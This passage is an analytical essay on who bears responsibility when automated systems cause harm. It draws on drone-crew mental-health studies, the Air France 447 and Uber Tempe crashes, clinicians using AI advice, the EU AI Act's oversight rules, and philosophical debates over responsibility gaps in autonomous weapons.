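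The evidence for this prediction is mostly historical. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead, which encouraged troops to kill and to classify people loosely as enemies. Barack Obama later said of the drone programme that its machinery "started becoming too easy". These examples show how an institution can lose restraint, but they don't measure individual operators' consciences. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge in a note that dehumanisation in the drone programme occurred mainly among policymakers, and that many accounts of drone use describe intimacy and strain.

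Alexander, a US Navy chaplain, makes the opposite prediction. He argues that operators may become *morally enmeshed* with autonomous weapons and feel responsible for what the weapons do. He draws on the philosopher Bruno Latour, who treats a person and a tool with a shared goal as one combined actor. Alexander compares the operator to a Marine who cannot steer a bullet after firing it but still feels responsible for where it lands. The comparison is imperfect because the Marine aimed and fired, while the supervisor of an autonomous weapon may have done neither. Alexander also makes a closer comparison, to a company commander who may feel responsible for a crime by one of his Marines even though the Marine acted on his own judgment.

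Alexander also cites research on bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan, who named their robots, sometimes held something like a funeral for a destroyed one, and rarely risked their own lives to protect one. This is good evidence of attachment, but a soldier can be fond of a machine without feeling guilty about what it does. Another paper he quotes partly weakens his case. It suggests that people may feel a robot they steer remotely is part of themselves, but respond to an autonomous robot much as they would to another person. A supervisor might then blame the drone as she would a reckless colleague. The drone simulation by Faas and colleagues also suggests that an operator left with a single option may feel less responsible.

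Galliott expects autonomous weapons to spare some soldiers, but he suggests that losing control could itself injure an operator, as might happen if a system prevented her from overseeing an attack in line with her own values. Both claims can be true, because a weapon could spare the pilot it replaces but injure the person who supervises it. The injury would be the kind Shay describes if the operator believed that her superiors had knowingly given her a duty without the means to carry it out.

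The predictions are harder to test than they look, because two of them imply that operators will report little distress:

| Prediction | Distress after a wrongful strike | Concern about whether strikes are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons spare the operator | Low | Unchanged |
| They dull her conscience | Low | Reduced |
| They bind her to the machine's acts | High | Unchanged |

A survey that measured only distress could not distinguish a supervisor who has rightly accepted that she was powerless from one who no longer cares. An early survey could also find low distress in people who later develop moral injury. Alexander points out that people who feel detached during a war may reflect on what they did long after they leave the service.

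### The evidence from drone crews

Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. Their 2013 paper in the Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center's *Medical Surveillance Monthly Report* covers 2003 to 2011. Drone pilots had 25.0 new mental-health outcomes per 1,000 person-years, counting both diagnoses and counselling, and the other pilots had 15.9.

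That is a difference of 57%, but the groups were not alike. For example, 27% of the drone pilots had a record of earlier mental-health problems, compared with 16% of the others. After Otto and Webber adjusted for this and for age, deployments and time in service, the drone pilots' rate was 1.1 times that of the other pilots, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 1.5. Neither this difference nor those in PTSD, depression and anxiety were statistically significant. But the study doesn't show that the rates were equal, because the interval runs from a rate 10% lower to one 50% higher.

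It also cannot isolate the effect of remote warfare. Only 82 of the drone pilots had never deployed, and most had previously deployed as pilots of crewed aircraft. The comparison group had been to war too, so similar rates would suggest that the two jobs are about equally hard on pilots, not that flying drones is harmless. Otto had expected drone pilots to do worse. Kelly's *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots* quotes her telling the New York Times that they "witness the carnage" while other pilots leave as soon as possible.

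Reviews of the research are less reassuring. According to Military Times, *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*, by Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues, concluded that drone crews generally have more psychiatric symptoms than crews of manned aircraft. Alexander quotes another review, by Rajiv Saini and colleagues, as saying that studies have "consistently" found this, which is too strong given Otto and Webber's result. In *Post-traumatic stress disorder among U.S. Army drone operators*, Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022) even found a lower risk of PTSD among the Army's operators, and could not say why.

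Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers count. Medical records leave out people who never sought help, but a questionnaire can pick up their symptoms. Researchers also study different groups. In Air Force records up to 2019, drone pilots had a lower rate of PTSD diagnoses than airmen in other jobs, while the other members of drone crews had a higher rate.

The most specific estimate comes from *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2019), which studied 715 drone personnel who had all witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time. Of these, 44 (6.15%) met the symptom criteria for PTSD. Devitt cites this as a rate for drone pilots, but it applies only to personnel who had witnessed such events, and the rate among all drone personnel could be lower. Estimates for combat-exposed troops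 that Chappelle lists in another paper range from 7.6% to 18%, though differences in method make a direct comparison unsafe.

In the 2019 study, the number of events in which bystanders died predicted PTSD symptoms, and so did a sense of shared responsibility for a bystander's death (Center for Deployment Psychology, *By the Numbers*, 2019). This fits the idea that feeling responsible is harmful in itself, but guilt is also common in PTSD, so the disorder may have led some people to feel responsible. The result also doesn't show how much control these people had over the deaths.

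Other causes of distress are easy to mistake for moral injury. Drone crews work long rotating shifts and go home to their families after each one, without the close-knit unit they would have on a deployment. In a survey that Otto and Webber cite, 19.5% of crew members on armed Predator and Reaper drones reported high emotional exhaustion, compared with 33.0% on the Global Hawk, which carries no weapons. Killing cannot explain the higher rate among Global Hawk crews. They might suffer more because they can only watch, but the survey did not test this, and working conditions alone may explain the rate.

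Intelligence analysts also watch strikes without firing. Tennies (2019) writes that almost a quarter of the analysts who support remote operations suffer "mental health injuries", and that some had insomnia, depression or nightmares up to three years after leaving the military. The analysts' position is closer to the drone supervisor's, but "mental health injuries" is a broad term that could include exhaustion from shift work.

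### What medical records miss

Medical records are a poor measure of moral injury because doctors have no diagnosis to enter for it. A person with moral injury appears in the records only if she also has a recognised condition, such as depression, or a problem that a counsellor records. She also has to ask for help, and *Air Force physician committed to pilot advocacy* (Patterson, 2024) cites a military estimate that 60–70% of personnel with mental health problems do not ask for it.

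Suppose that 100 operators have moral injury, that 30 of them also have a diagnosable condition, and that 65% of those 30 never seek care. Only 10 or 11 of the 100 would then appear in the records, each listed under the diagnosed condition rather than moral injury.

Pilots have a particular reason to hide mental-health problems. When Otto and Webber wrote, the Air Force immediately grounded a pilot who received a mental-health diagnosis, and the pilot typically had to spend six months to a year free of symptoms and medication before applying to fly again. This helps explain why pilots have lower recorded rates of diagnosis than other airmen. It does not by itself explain why drone pilots had rates similar to those of other pilots, since both groups could lose their flying status. If half the cases in each group went unrecorded, including them would double both rates and leave the ratio between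 them unchanged. Drone pilots would look misleadingly healthy compared with other pilots only if they concealed a larger share of their cases.

Otto and Webber also stopped following pilots who left active service, so they could not detect distress that began later. Braun adds that people may stay silent about moral injury because its status is much less clear than that of PTSD. Many armed forces have come to treat PTSD as an honourable wound, but moral injury raises questions about what a person chose to do. A supervisor under investigation may also fear that telling a doctor she feels guilty will sound like a confession.

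Devitt proposes interviewing operators about when in a decision they felt responsible, free to use their own judgment and able to act. Comparing their answers with the system's log would identify operators who feel responsible for events they could not have changed, and those who don't feel responsible for events they could have changed. Researchers would have to keep the interviews out of disciplinary inquiries, or operators would have good reason not to answer honestly.

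## How does the problem appear in cars, aircraft and hospitals?

Drivers, pilots and clinicians can also take the blame for the failures of automated systems they only partly control, though few are as powerless as the supervisor of the three drones. Their cases are often easier to judge than military ones, because independent investigators may publish what the person and the machine each did.

### The moral crumple zone

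A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) explains in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, because the operator takes the blame despite having had limited control. This can happen without anyone intending it.

Elish doesn't expect a moral crumple zone to form in every accident. After the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients overdoses, the press blamed a computer error rather than the technicians. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no sign of the overdoses except patients' reports of pain. Moral crumple zones are more likely just after a highly publicised accident, when reporters can point to an operator but investigations are unfinished. Elish studies how the public assigns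 blame rather than who is legally liable, but she thinks public opinion can influence official reports and the law.

### Air France Flight 447

One of Elish's main cases is the Air France flight from Brazil to France that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft was an Airbus A330, whose computers normally override any command that would make it stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

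Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so the aircraft switched to a mode that gave the pilots primary control and no longer protected them from a stall. An alarm signaled the change. One of the two junior pilots then pulled back on his stick, raising the nose, and a few seconds later a synthetic voice announced a stall.

The wings should have met the air at about 3 degrees, and a stall begins at about 10. The angle reached 23 degrees and later 41, so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The controls also gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes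 and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

The French accident investigators concluded that the frozen sensors started the chain of events and the crew's responses led to the crash. They also listed the system's feedback and the crew's training among the causes. According to Elish, American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

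Elish argues that the rules encourage people to blame pilots. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the autopilot does that and the pilot then makes a mistake, only the pilot has officially failed. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbuses, so they had little practice at what they suddenly had to do.

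The crew still had more agency than the term "crumple zone" might suggest. Elish accepts that they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, and nothing prevented them from keeping the nose down. But they misread the situation, and their understanding of it depended on their own skill, their training and the aircraft's confusing signals. A few American headlines are also limited evidence of how people blamed them, since the official investigation named several causes. Elish acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall, so the accident is not a reason to remove it.

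### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

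| Seconds before impact | The driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as "other", a stationary unknown object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
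| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will stay in the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other", now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
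| 0.02 | Disengages when Vasquez takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although they trained their operators to watch for them.

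Other design choices left the last seconds to Vasquez. Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the system waited one second after detecting an emergency. This gave it time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but it did not alert her when the second began. The system also did not brake hard to soften a crash if its maximum permitted braking could not prevent it. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, too late for anyone to react.

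The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving the car. The companies said the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes were not designed to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its braking would have avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got a broadly similar result on a test track with a real car and a crash dummy.

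About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting two people in each car. One had watched the road while the other recorded unusual events. A new tablet made recording easier, so Uber gave both jobs to one operator, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, even though Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban in less than a year. NTSB investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

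### Could Vasquez have prevented it?

The case against Vasquez is also strong. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed that she had not.

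The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. Even a careful driver might have missed her when the system first detected her, because the car was still coming out of a bend. Once the road straightened, though, she was in plain view and the street lighting was adequate. Vasquez had little time, but she had working brakes within reach, whereas the drone supervisor's abort could not have arrived in time.

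The NTSB called the distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people monitor a system poorly because it rarely fails. This explains well why an operator's attention drifts, and Uber should have planned for it. It is a weaker excuse for watching television, which the NTSB also described as deliberate. The agency named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective supervision of operators, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB's finding of probable cause does not assign fault or legal liability.

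Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that he would not rule out charges against the driver. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company. According to Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019), prosecutors had not decided by that November whether to charge the driver, Vasquez. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

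Vasquez could have watched the road, so she is a poor example of responsibility without agency. But her case shows how a person can be at fault and still take blame that belongs partly to others. Uber's managers had decided to rely mainly on one person's attention to protect against errors they knew an experimental system would make. After the crash, the company kept Volvo's emergency braking on, installed cameras that alerted operators who looked away for several seconds, and put a second operator back in each car, which it could have done earlier without new technology.

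### Clinicians who follow or override

A clinician usually has more time than Vasquez did, but an opaque recommendation can put her in the same dilemma as an officer who approves targets. If she follows a system's advice and it harms the patient, people will ask why she didn't spot the error. If she overrides it and the patient gets worse, they will ask why she ignored a tool that the hospital bought for its accuracy. She could ask a human colleague to explain his reasoning, but Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023) point out in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* that she may be unable to examine the system's.

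Better accuracy doesn't remove this problem. Suppose 1,000 patients each need one of two treatments. The doctor would choose correctly for 80% of them and the system for 90%, and their errors are independent. They disagree about 260 patients, and the system is right about 180 of these. If the doctor can't tell which 180, she does best by always following the system, which halves the number of wrong treatments from 200 to 100. But she had first chosen the right treatment for 80 of those 100 patients, and each of them could reasonably ask why she changed her mind.

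Some writers call a clinician in this position a *liability sink*, because she absorbs the liability for a system's mistakes. They point to how companies present their products, as when an IBM executive said that Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments, "does not make decisions on what a doctor should do". If the software only gives advice, the clinician made the decision and is the obvious person to blame or sue. Smith and colleagues, who use Elish's term for the same problem, argue that the developer then has less reason to make the system safer. Professional regulators can also end a clinician's career, but developers have no comparable regulator.

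One objection is that clinicians rarely pay the damages themselves, because their employers are usually liable for what they do at work. Smith and colleagues reply that a lawsuit can still harm a clinician personally and professionally, and that the developer escapes the cost whether the doctor or the hospital pays. Still, for clinicians, "absorbing the loss" often means a damaged career or a troubled conscience rather than a financial loss.

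*Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) explains that in Germany the attending physician, the medical director, the hospital or all of them may have to answer for a bad outcome, depending on their contracts. A patient can still sue the attending physician personally for malpractice. Bleher and Braun see this as a chance to distribute responsibility more fairly, and think a responsibility gap arises only if institutions manage it badly. These arguments are about how the law and incentives work, and don't show how often clinicians have been held responsible for a machine's mistake.

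Another objection is that a senior clinician's job is to judge the advice she receives, whether it comes from a colleague or a computer. This is fair if she can examine the reasons for the advice. Smith and colleagues accept that their argument would be weaker if systems could produce clear explanations of their advice, but they doubt that complex systems ever will.

Clinicians may also be less free to refuse an AI system than they seem. In an example from Smith and colleagues, a national health body approves a system, the hospital buys it and expects staff to use it, the doctor's insurer also expects her to use it, and the patient asks for it. No one has ordered the doctor to use the system, but she would find it hard to refuse.

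### What is known about clinicians and nurses?

Two 2026 articles on clinicians' responsibility make ethical arguments and contain no new data. In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) write that clinicians increasingly have to answer for outputs they cannot verify, and that this may cause confusion, anxiety and lasting uncertainty. They also hold that a clinician who refuses, without justification, to use a tool proven to reduce errors would be failing in her professional duty. A clinician could therefore be blamed either for a tool's errors or for rejecting the tool without good reason.

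Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate by Rosenbacke and colleagues that *false confirmation* occurs in 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are. In false confirmation, the system agrees with a clinician's mistaken assessment and she accepts the agreement uncritically. The top of the range needs some caution, because the clinician and the system must be wrong together. A rate of 30% is possible only if each is wrong at least 30% of the time. In the example with 1,000 patients, both are wrong about only 20, or 2%. These errors are still the hardest for the doctor to catch, because she sees no disagreement that would prompt her to look again.

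Ulrich, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses*, write that responsible use of AI in a clinic "lies squarely with the human actor", in this case the nurse. But they also cite the American Nurses Association's view that moral agency requires freedom from constraints on ethical action. A nurse whose hospital requires her to use a tool may not have that freedom. Ulrich and colleagues also expect nurses to justify decisions that differ from an AI's recommendation. If a hospital asked for reasons only when a nurse disagreed with the AI, following its recommendation would be easier to defend, even when she had good reason to doubt it.

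Neither article measured distress. Researchers could test the claims by asking nurses whether they felt able to reject an AI's recommendation, and how they felt after following one that harmed a patient. They would need to compare the answers with those of nurses who made similar mistakes without AI, since any serious clinical error can be distressing.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law is meant to give people who oversee AI some of the control they need. The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems for certain sensitive uses and products as *high-risk*, and Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate, an overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Article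 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These articles cover knowledge, means and freedom, but set no minimum time for a person to respond. A regulator would have to decide whether oversight is effective when, for example, an alert sounds 0.2 seconds before a crash. Telling a doctor about automation bias doesn't help her recognise which recommendation is wrong.

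The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect in July moved their starting dates. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as many medical devices.

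Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and civil aircraft, which have their own safety rules. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the three drones even if a European army owned them.

### How war differs

People in civilian settings can sometimes consent to the risk. Passengers choose to fly, and patients can refuse a treatment, although Smith and colleagues note that this right does not clearly extend to the tools a doctor uses to reach a diagnosis. Herzberg had not agreed to take part in Uber's test, just as civilians in a war have no say in the software an army uses near them.

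Having little time to decide is less dangerous when there is something safe to do in the meantime. A car can usually brake, and a doctor can often order another test. The pilots of Flight 447 had over four minutes, but they could not stop the aircraft while they decided what to do. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado believed waiting might kill them. An officer approving a strike on a building can often wait. If she has only seconds to check the target, the reason may be a superior's schedule rather than a threat from the enemy.

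Investigations also differ in their independence and openness. The NTSB was independent of Uber and published its findings 20 months after the crash. American law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in lawsuits for damages, which may make people more willing to tell investigators what happened. The Pentagon investigated its own strike on the school at Minab and has not published the report. Armed forces have legitimate secrets, but when they withhold a report, outsiders can't check whether an operator had as much control as her superiors claim.

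Insurance can pay an injured person without ruining the driver or doctor involved. But it covers only money. It could not have spared Vasquez her probation, and it doesn't restore a doctor's licence or ease her guilt. Ordinary policies also commonly exclude war damage, so the family of someone killed in a military strike may have no insurer to turn to.

The sharpest difference is probably the freedom to refuse. Vasquez could take control by touching the brake, and a pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft. Even a doctor under pressure can usually override a recommendation without committing a crime. A soldier, however, can be prosecuted for disobeying a lawful order. She must refuse a clearly unlawful one, but if she can't check the target, she may have no way of knowing that she should refuse.

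## Can a person justly be held responsible for what they could not control?

Most philosophers think it is unfair to blame someone for an outcome she could not control, unless she lost control through her own earlier fault. They disagree about whether autonomous machines cause harm that nobody controlled. Those who think somebody did have control usually point to an earlier decision, such as the decision to use the machine. Such a decision can be a good reason to blame a commander or a designer, but rarely a junior operator, who did not make it.

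### Two arguments for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with ordinary devices, whose behavior the manufacturer specifies. An operator who uses a device as specified becomes responsible for the results. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

This division breaks down when a machine continues to learn in use. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that records what each stretch of ground looks like and how hard it was to cross, and then uses these records to choose a route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator did not steer it there, and the programmer can say that the software was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered on Mars. Some of these machines learn by trial and error, so their designers have to allow mistakes. The argument has two premises:

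1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among suitable alternatives.
2. Machines that learn in use sometimes cause harm that nobody had enough control to prevent.

Therefore, for some of the harm these machines cause, it is unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias also describes a technician who steers an ordinary remote-controlled vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias concludes that neither the technician nor anyone else is responsible. It seems right to excuse the technician, whose position is much like the drone supervisor's. But whether anyone else was responsible depends on facts that the example leaves out, such as who decided to keep driving in the sandstorm.

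Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a related argument about war. He asks whom we could put on trial for the bombing of surrendering soldiers in the thought experiment that Kneer and Christen later adapted. His argument adds these premises:

3. An army may use a type of weapon only if it is usually possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
4. It is unfair to hold the designers responsible, unless they were negligent, because an autonomous weapon can make choices they did not predict or encourage.
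5. It is unfair to hold the commander responsible, because his orders did not determine what the weapon chose to do.
6. Nobody can hold the weapon itself responsible, because it cannot suffer and so cannot undergo punishment.
7. There is no other person or group to hold responsible.

Therefore, it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow defends premise 3 as the minimum respect owed to the enemy. He argues that an army treats people like vermin if it kills them without anyone being responsible for the decision, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that nobody may be to blame for some accidents in war, so he objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

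Premise 5 is narrower than it looks, because Sparrow thinks commanders stop being responsible only when weapons really choose their own targets. He compares the autonomous weapons of 2007 to long-range artillery, whose users accept the risk that a shell will land off target and are responsible if it does. He does not say exactly when a weapon starts really choosing its own targets, and it is unclear whether the three drones, which attack anything their software classifies as a military vehicle, have reached that point.

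He compares more advanced weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control them but are too immature to be fully responsible. This comparison also supports his critics, because an officer who sends children into battle is clearly to blame for sending them, and probably for much of what they do there, although he doesn't control each child's actions.

### The person who starts the machine

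Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, rejects premise 5. He imagines an automated car factory that does nothing until a person presses a start button. One day a part is missing, so the robots improvise a replacement and produce a car that differs from the design. In Calderonio's view the robots have not decided anything, because they are still carrying out a process that a person started and that they cannot refuse. Unlike children, who eventually act without their parents, an AI system always needs someone to activate it. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon therefore controls whether the attack takes place and can foresee that the weapon may make mistakes, so he is open to blame if it kills the wrong person.

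Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* also holds that a commander who lets a machine carry out an attack remains responsible for it. Filler warns that leaders may use AI as a "moral car wash" to make violence seem technically authorised and no longer their own doing. His argument is a good answer to a commander who blames the software for a strike he ordered.

However, a person can start a process without controlling its outcome. The strike on the truck also depended on the technician who fuelled the drones. And a commander may foresee that a weapon will sometimes make mistakes without foreseeing a particular mistake. Suppose that a weapon hits the wrong target in 1 of every 1,000 attacks, and that the crews it replaced did so in 1 of every 100. A commander who orders 1,000 attacks can expect one wrongful strike instead of ten. He controlled the risk and reduced it. He should have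 to justify his decision, but it is hard to say what he did wrong. Calderonio similarly concedes that, in the factory case, holding the person who pressed start entirely responsible for an unforeseeable result "may be too much".

The argument can also lead to the wrong person. If pressing the button is what matters, the supervisor is responsible because she activated the drones, even though she did so because her commander had ordered the mission. Another operator who took over her console after the launch would not have activated anything. Calderonio's reasoning depends on the commander having had a choice about whether to use the weapon, so it should apply to whoever made that choice rather than the person who pressed the button.

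### Blame for an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time to avoid a pedestrian. We still blame him, because he chose to drink and drive when he could have chosen otherwise. Philosophers call this *tracing*. It requires an earlier act that was itself wrong or careless, and a kind of result that the person could reasonably have foreseen. People who trace blame this way can accept premise 1, but they often reject premise 2, because someone may have had enough control before the machine did anything.

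Rafaela Vasquez, the operator of the Uber test car, lost her chance to prevent the crash because she was looking at her phone, so her lack of control in the last second does not excuse her.

Tracing also supports holding the drone commander responsible. By the time the drone turned towards the truck, he could do no more than the supervisor could, but a late abort was an entirely foreseeable result of relying on the slow link.

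A designer's responsibility depends largely on what they disclosed. Matthias and Sparrow both suggest that a manufacturer who clearly explains a system's limits can pass responsibility to those who use it anyway. This is reasonable if the warning reaches someone who can act on it, but reading about the slow link in a manual doesn't give the supervisor a faster one. Disclosure also doesn't excuse a designer who could easily have fixed the problem.

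One could trace almost anything back to the supervisor too. If she had not joined the army and accepted this posting, she would not have been at the console. But neither choice was a fault, and she could not have foreseen the strike on the truck when she made them. If she had noticed the slow link during an exercise and not reported it, she would be to blame for her silence, but someone would still need to ask whether a report would have changed anything.

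Tracing narrows the responsibility gap but does not remove it. If everyone took reasonable care and the software still made an unforeseeable mistake, there is no earlier fault to trace the mistake to.

### Sharing responsibility

Sparrow considers the designer, the commander and the machine one at a time. The philosopher Miller (2025) argues that people can be jointly responsible for something that none of them did alone, which would make premise 7 false. In his example, a soldier reports a man digging by a road, analysts confirm from drone video that he is planting a bomb, a commander gives the order to fire and an operator carries it out. Each intentionally does one part towards a shared end, and each is responsible for that part and, jointly with the others, for the man's death.

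Miller places responsibility on politicians and commanders who deploy an unpredictable weapon when they know, or should know, the danger. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. He doesn't mean that the group has a mind of its own or that all its members deserve equal blame. An operator's share, for example, may be smaller.

He also distinguishes an override that is physically possible from one that people can use in practice. If an operator has the time and information to stop a wrongful attack and does not, he is responsible for failing to stop it. But Miller also describes a weapon that a person could physically override, though never in time to make an informed judgment. In that case, he says the commanders who jointly decided to use the weapon are responsible for the outcome. This seems the right way to treat the supervisor, who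 had a working button but could not save the people in the truck by pressing it.

The account fits less well when people do not really act together. The analyst who logged a note about the Minab school in 2019 hardly shared a goal with the officers who approved a strike on it seven years later. The supervisor shared her commander's aim of destroying military vehicles, but she was trying to stop the drone when she pressed abort. To hold her jointly responsible for the deaths, Miller would have to rely on her earlier part in the mission and on what she knew about the risk.

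Miller also suggests that institutions can close gaps by redesigning roles, because people who take on a role acquire its duties. This would work for a commander who receives both the duty to test the link and the authority to cancel the mission. But if the army only added "prevents all wrongful strikes" to the supervisor's job description, it would give her another duty she could not carry out.

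### Answering for a death without being to blame

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) argues that responsibility involves several flexible practices: attributing an act to someone, asking for an explanation, and blaming and punishing. On this view, we already adjust these practices to people with limited abilities. We can therefore ask the commander why he used the drones and the designer how she tested them, even if neither had the full control that premise 1 requires.

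This meets part of Sparrow's demand for respect, because relatives could learn who made each decision and why. But they might still not learn what they most want to know, which is why the software mistook the truck for a military vehicle. If nobody can explain that, the commander can only give his reasons for using software that might make such a mistake. Asking for explanations could also harm the supervisor, because people may treat whoever has to explain a death as the person who caused it.

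*Responsibility gaps and technology* connects this dispute to an older one about the *reactive attitudes*, such as resentment and gratitude. The older dispute is partly about whether we should blame people because they are already responsible, or whether they are responsible because our practices make it appropriate to blame them. On the second view, new practices could close a gap. This doesn't mean a society could make powerless operators responsible simply by getting used to blaming them, because our practices also include excuses, and one of the best is that the person tried to stop the harm and couldn't.

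The philosopher Peter Königs argues that responsibility gaps, if they occur, need not worry us much. Many accidents are nobody's fault, and society copes by sharing the costs through taxes and insurance, as Matthias himself points out. In Friedman's classification in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, this view belongs with those that accept gaps but do not find them very troubling. Königs therefore disputes premise 3, not the claim that gaps exist.

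*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs someone, and handing them to a machine could spare a person the burden of making them. By contrast, Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision, even if a machine would have decided correctly.

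Both views carry risks in war. An army that welcomed responsibility gaps could choose weapons that spared it blame, which is different from suffering an unavoidable accident. But an army that accepted Susienka's demand might satisfy it only on paper, by requiring junior officers to sign for decisions they could not assess.

### Frankfurt's cases

Premise 1 requires that a person have alternatives. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged this requirement with a new kind of example. Suppose Jones is deciding whether to kill someone. Black wants the victim dead and can secretly control Jones's mind, but he will do so only if Jones is about to decide against the killing. Jones decides to kill for his own reasons, and Black never interferes. Jones could not have avoided the killing, yet he seems fully responsible for it.

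If Frankfurt is right, having no alternative is not always an excuse, but it does not follow that the supervisor is responsible for deaths she could not prevent. Jones wanted the killing and carried it out, and Black's plan played no part in what happened. The supervisor did not want the strike and tried to stop it, but failed because the link was slow. Frankfurt himself proposed that a person is not responsible for doing something if he did it *only because* he could not have done otherwise. This would still excuse someone whose opposition made no difference because she lacked the means to act on it.

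A closer military equivalent would be a supervisor who sees the civilians, wants them dead and decides not to press the abort button. She does not know that the link has failed and the button would do nothing. She is plainly to blame for her decision, but it is less clear that she is responsible for the deaths.

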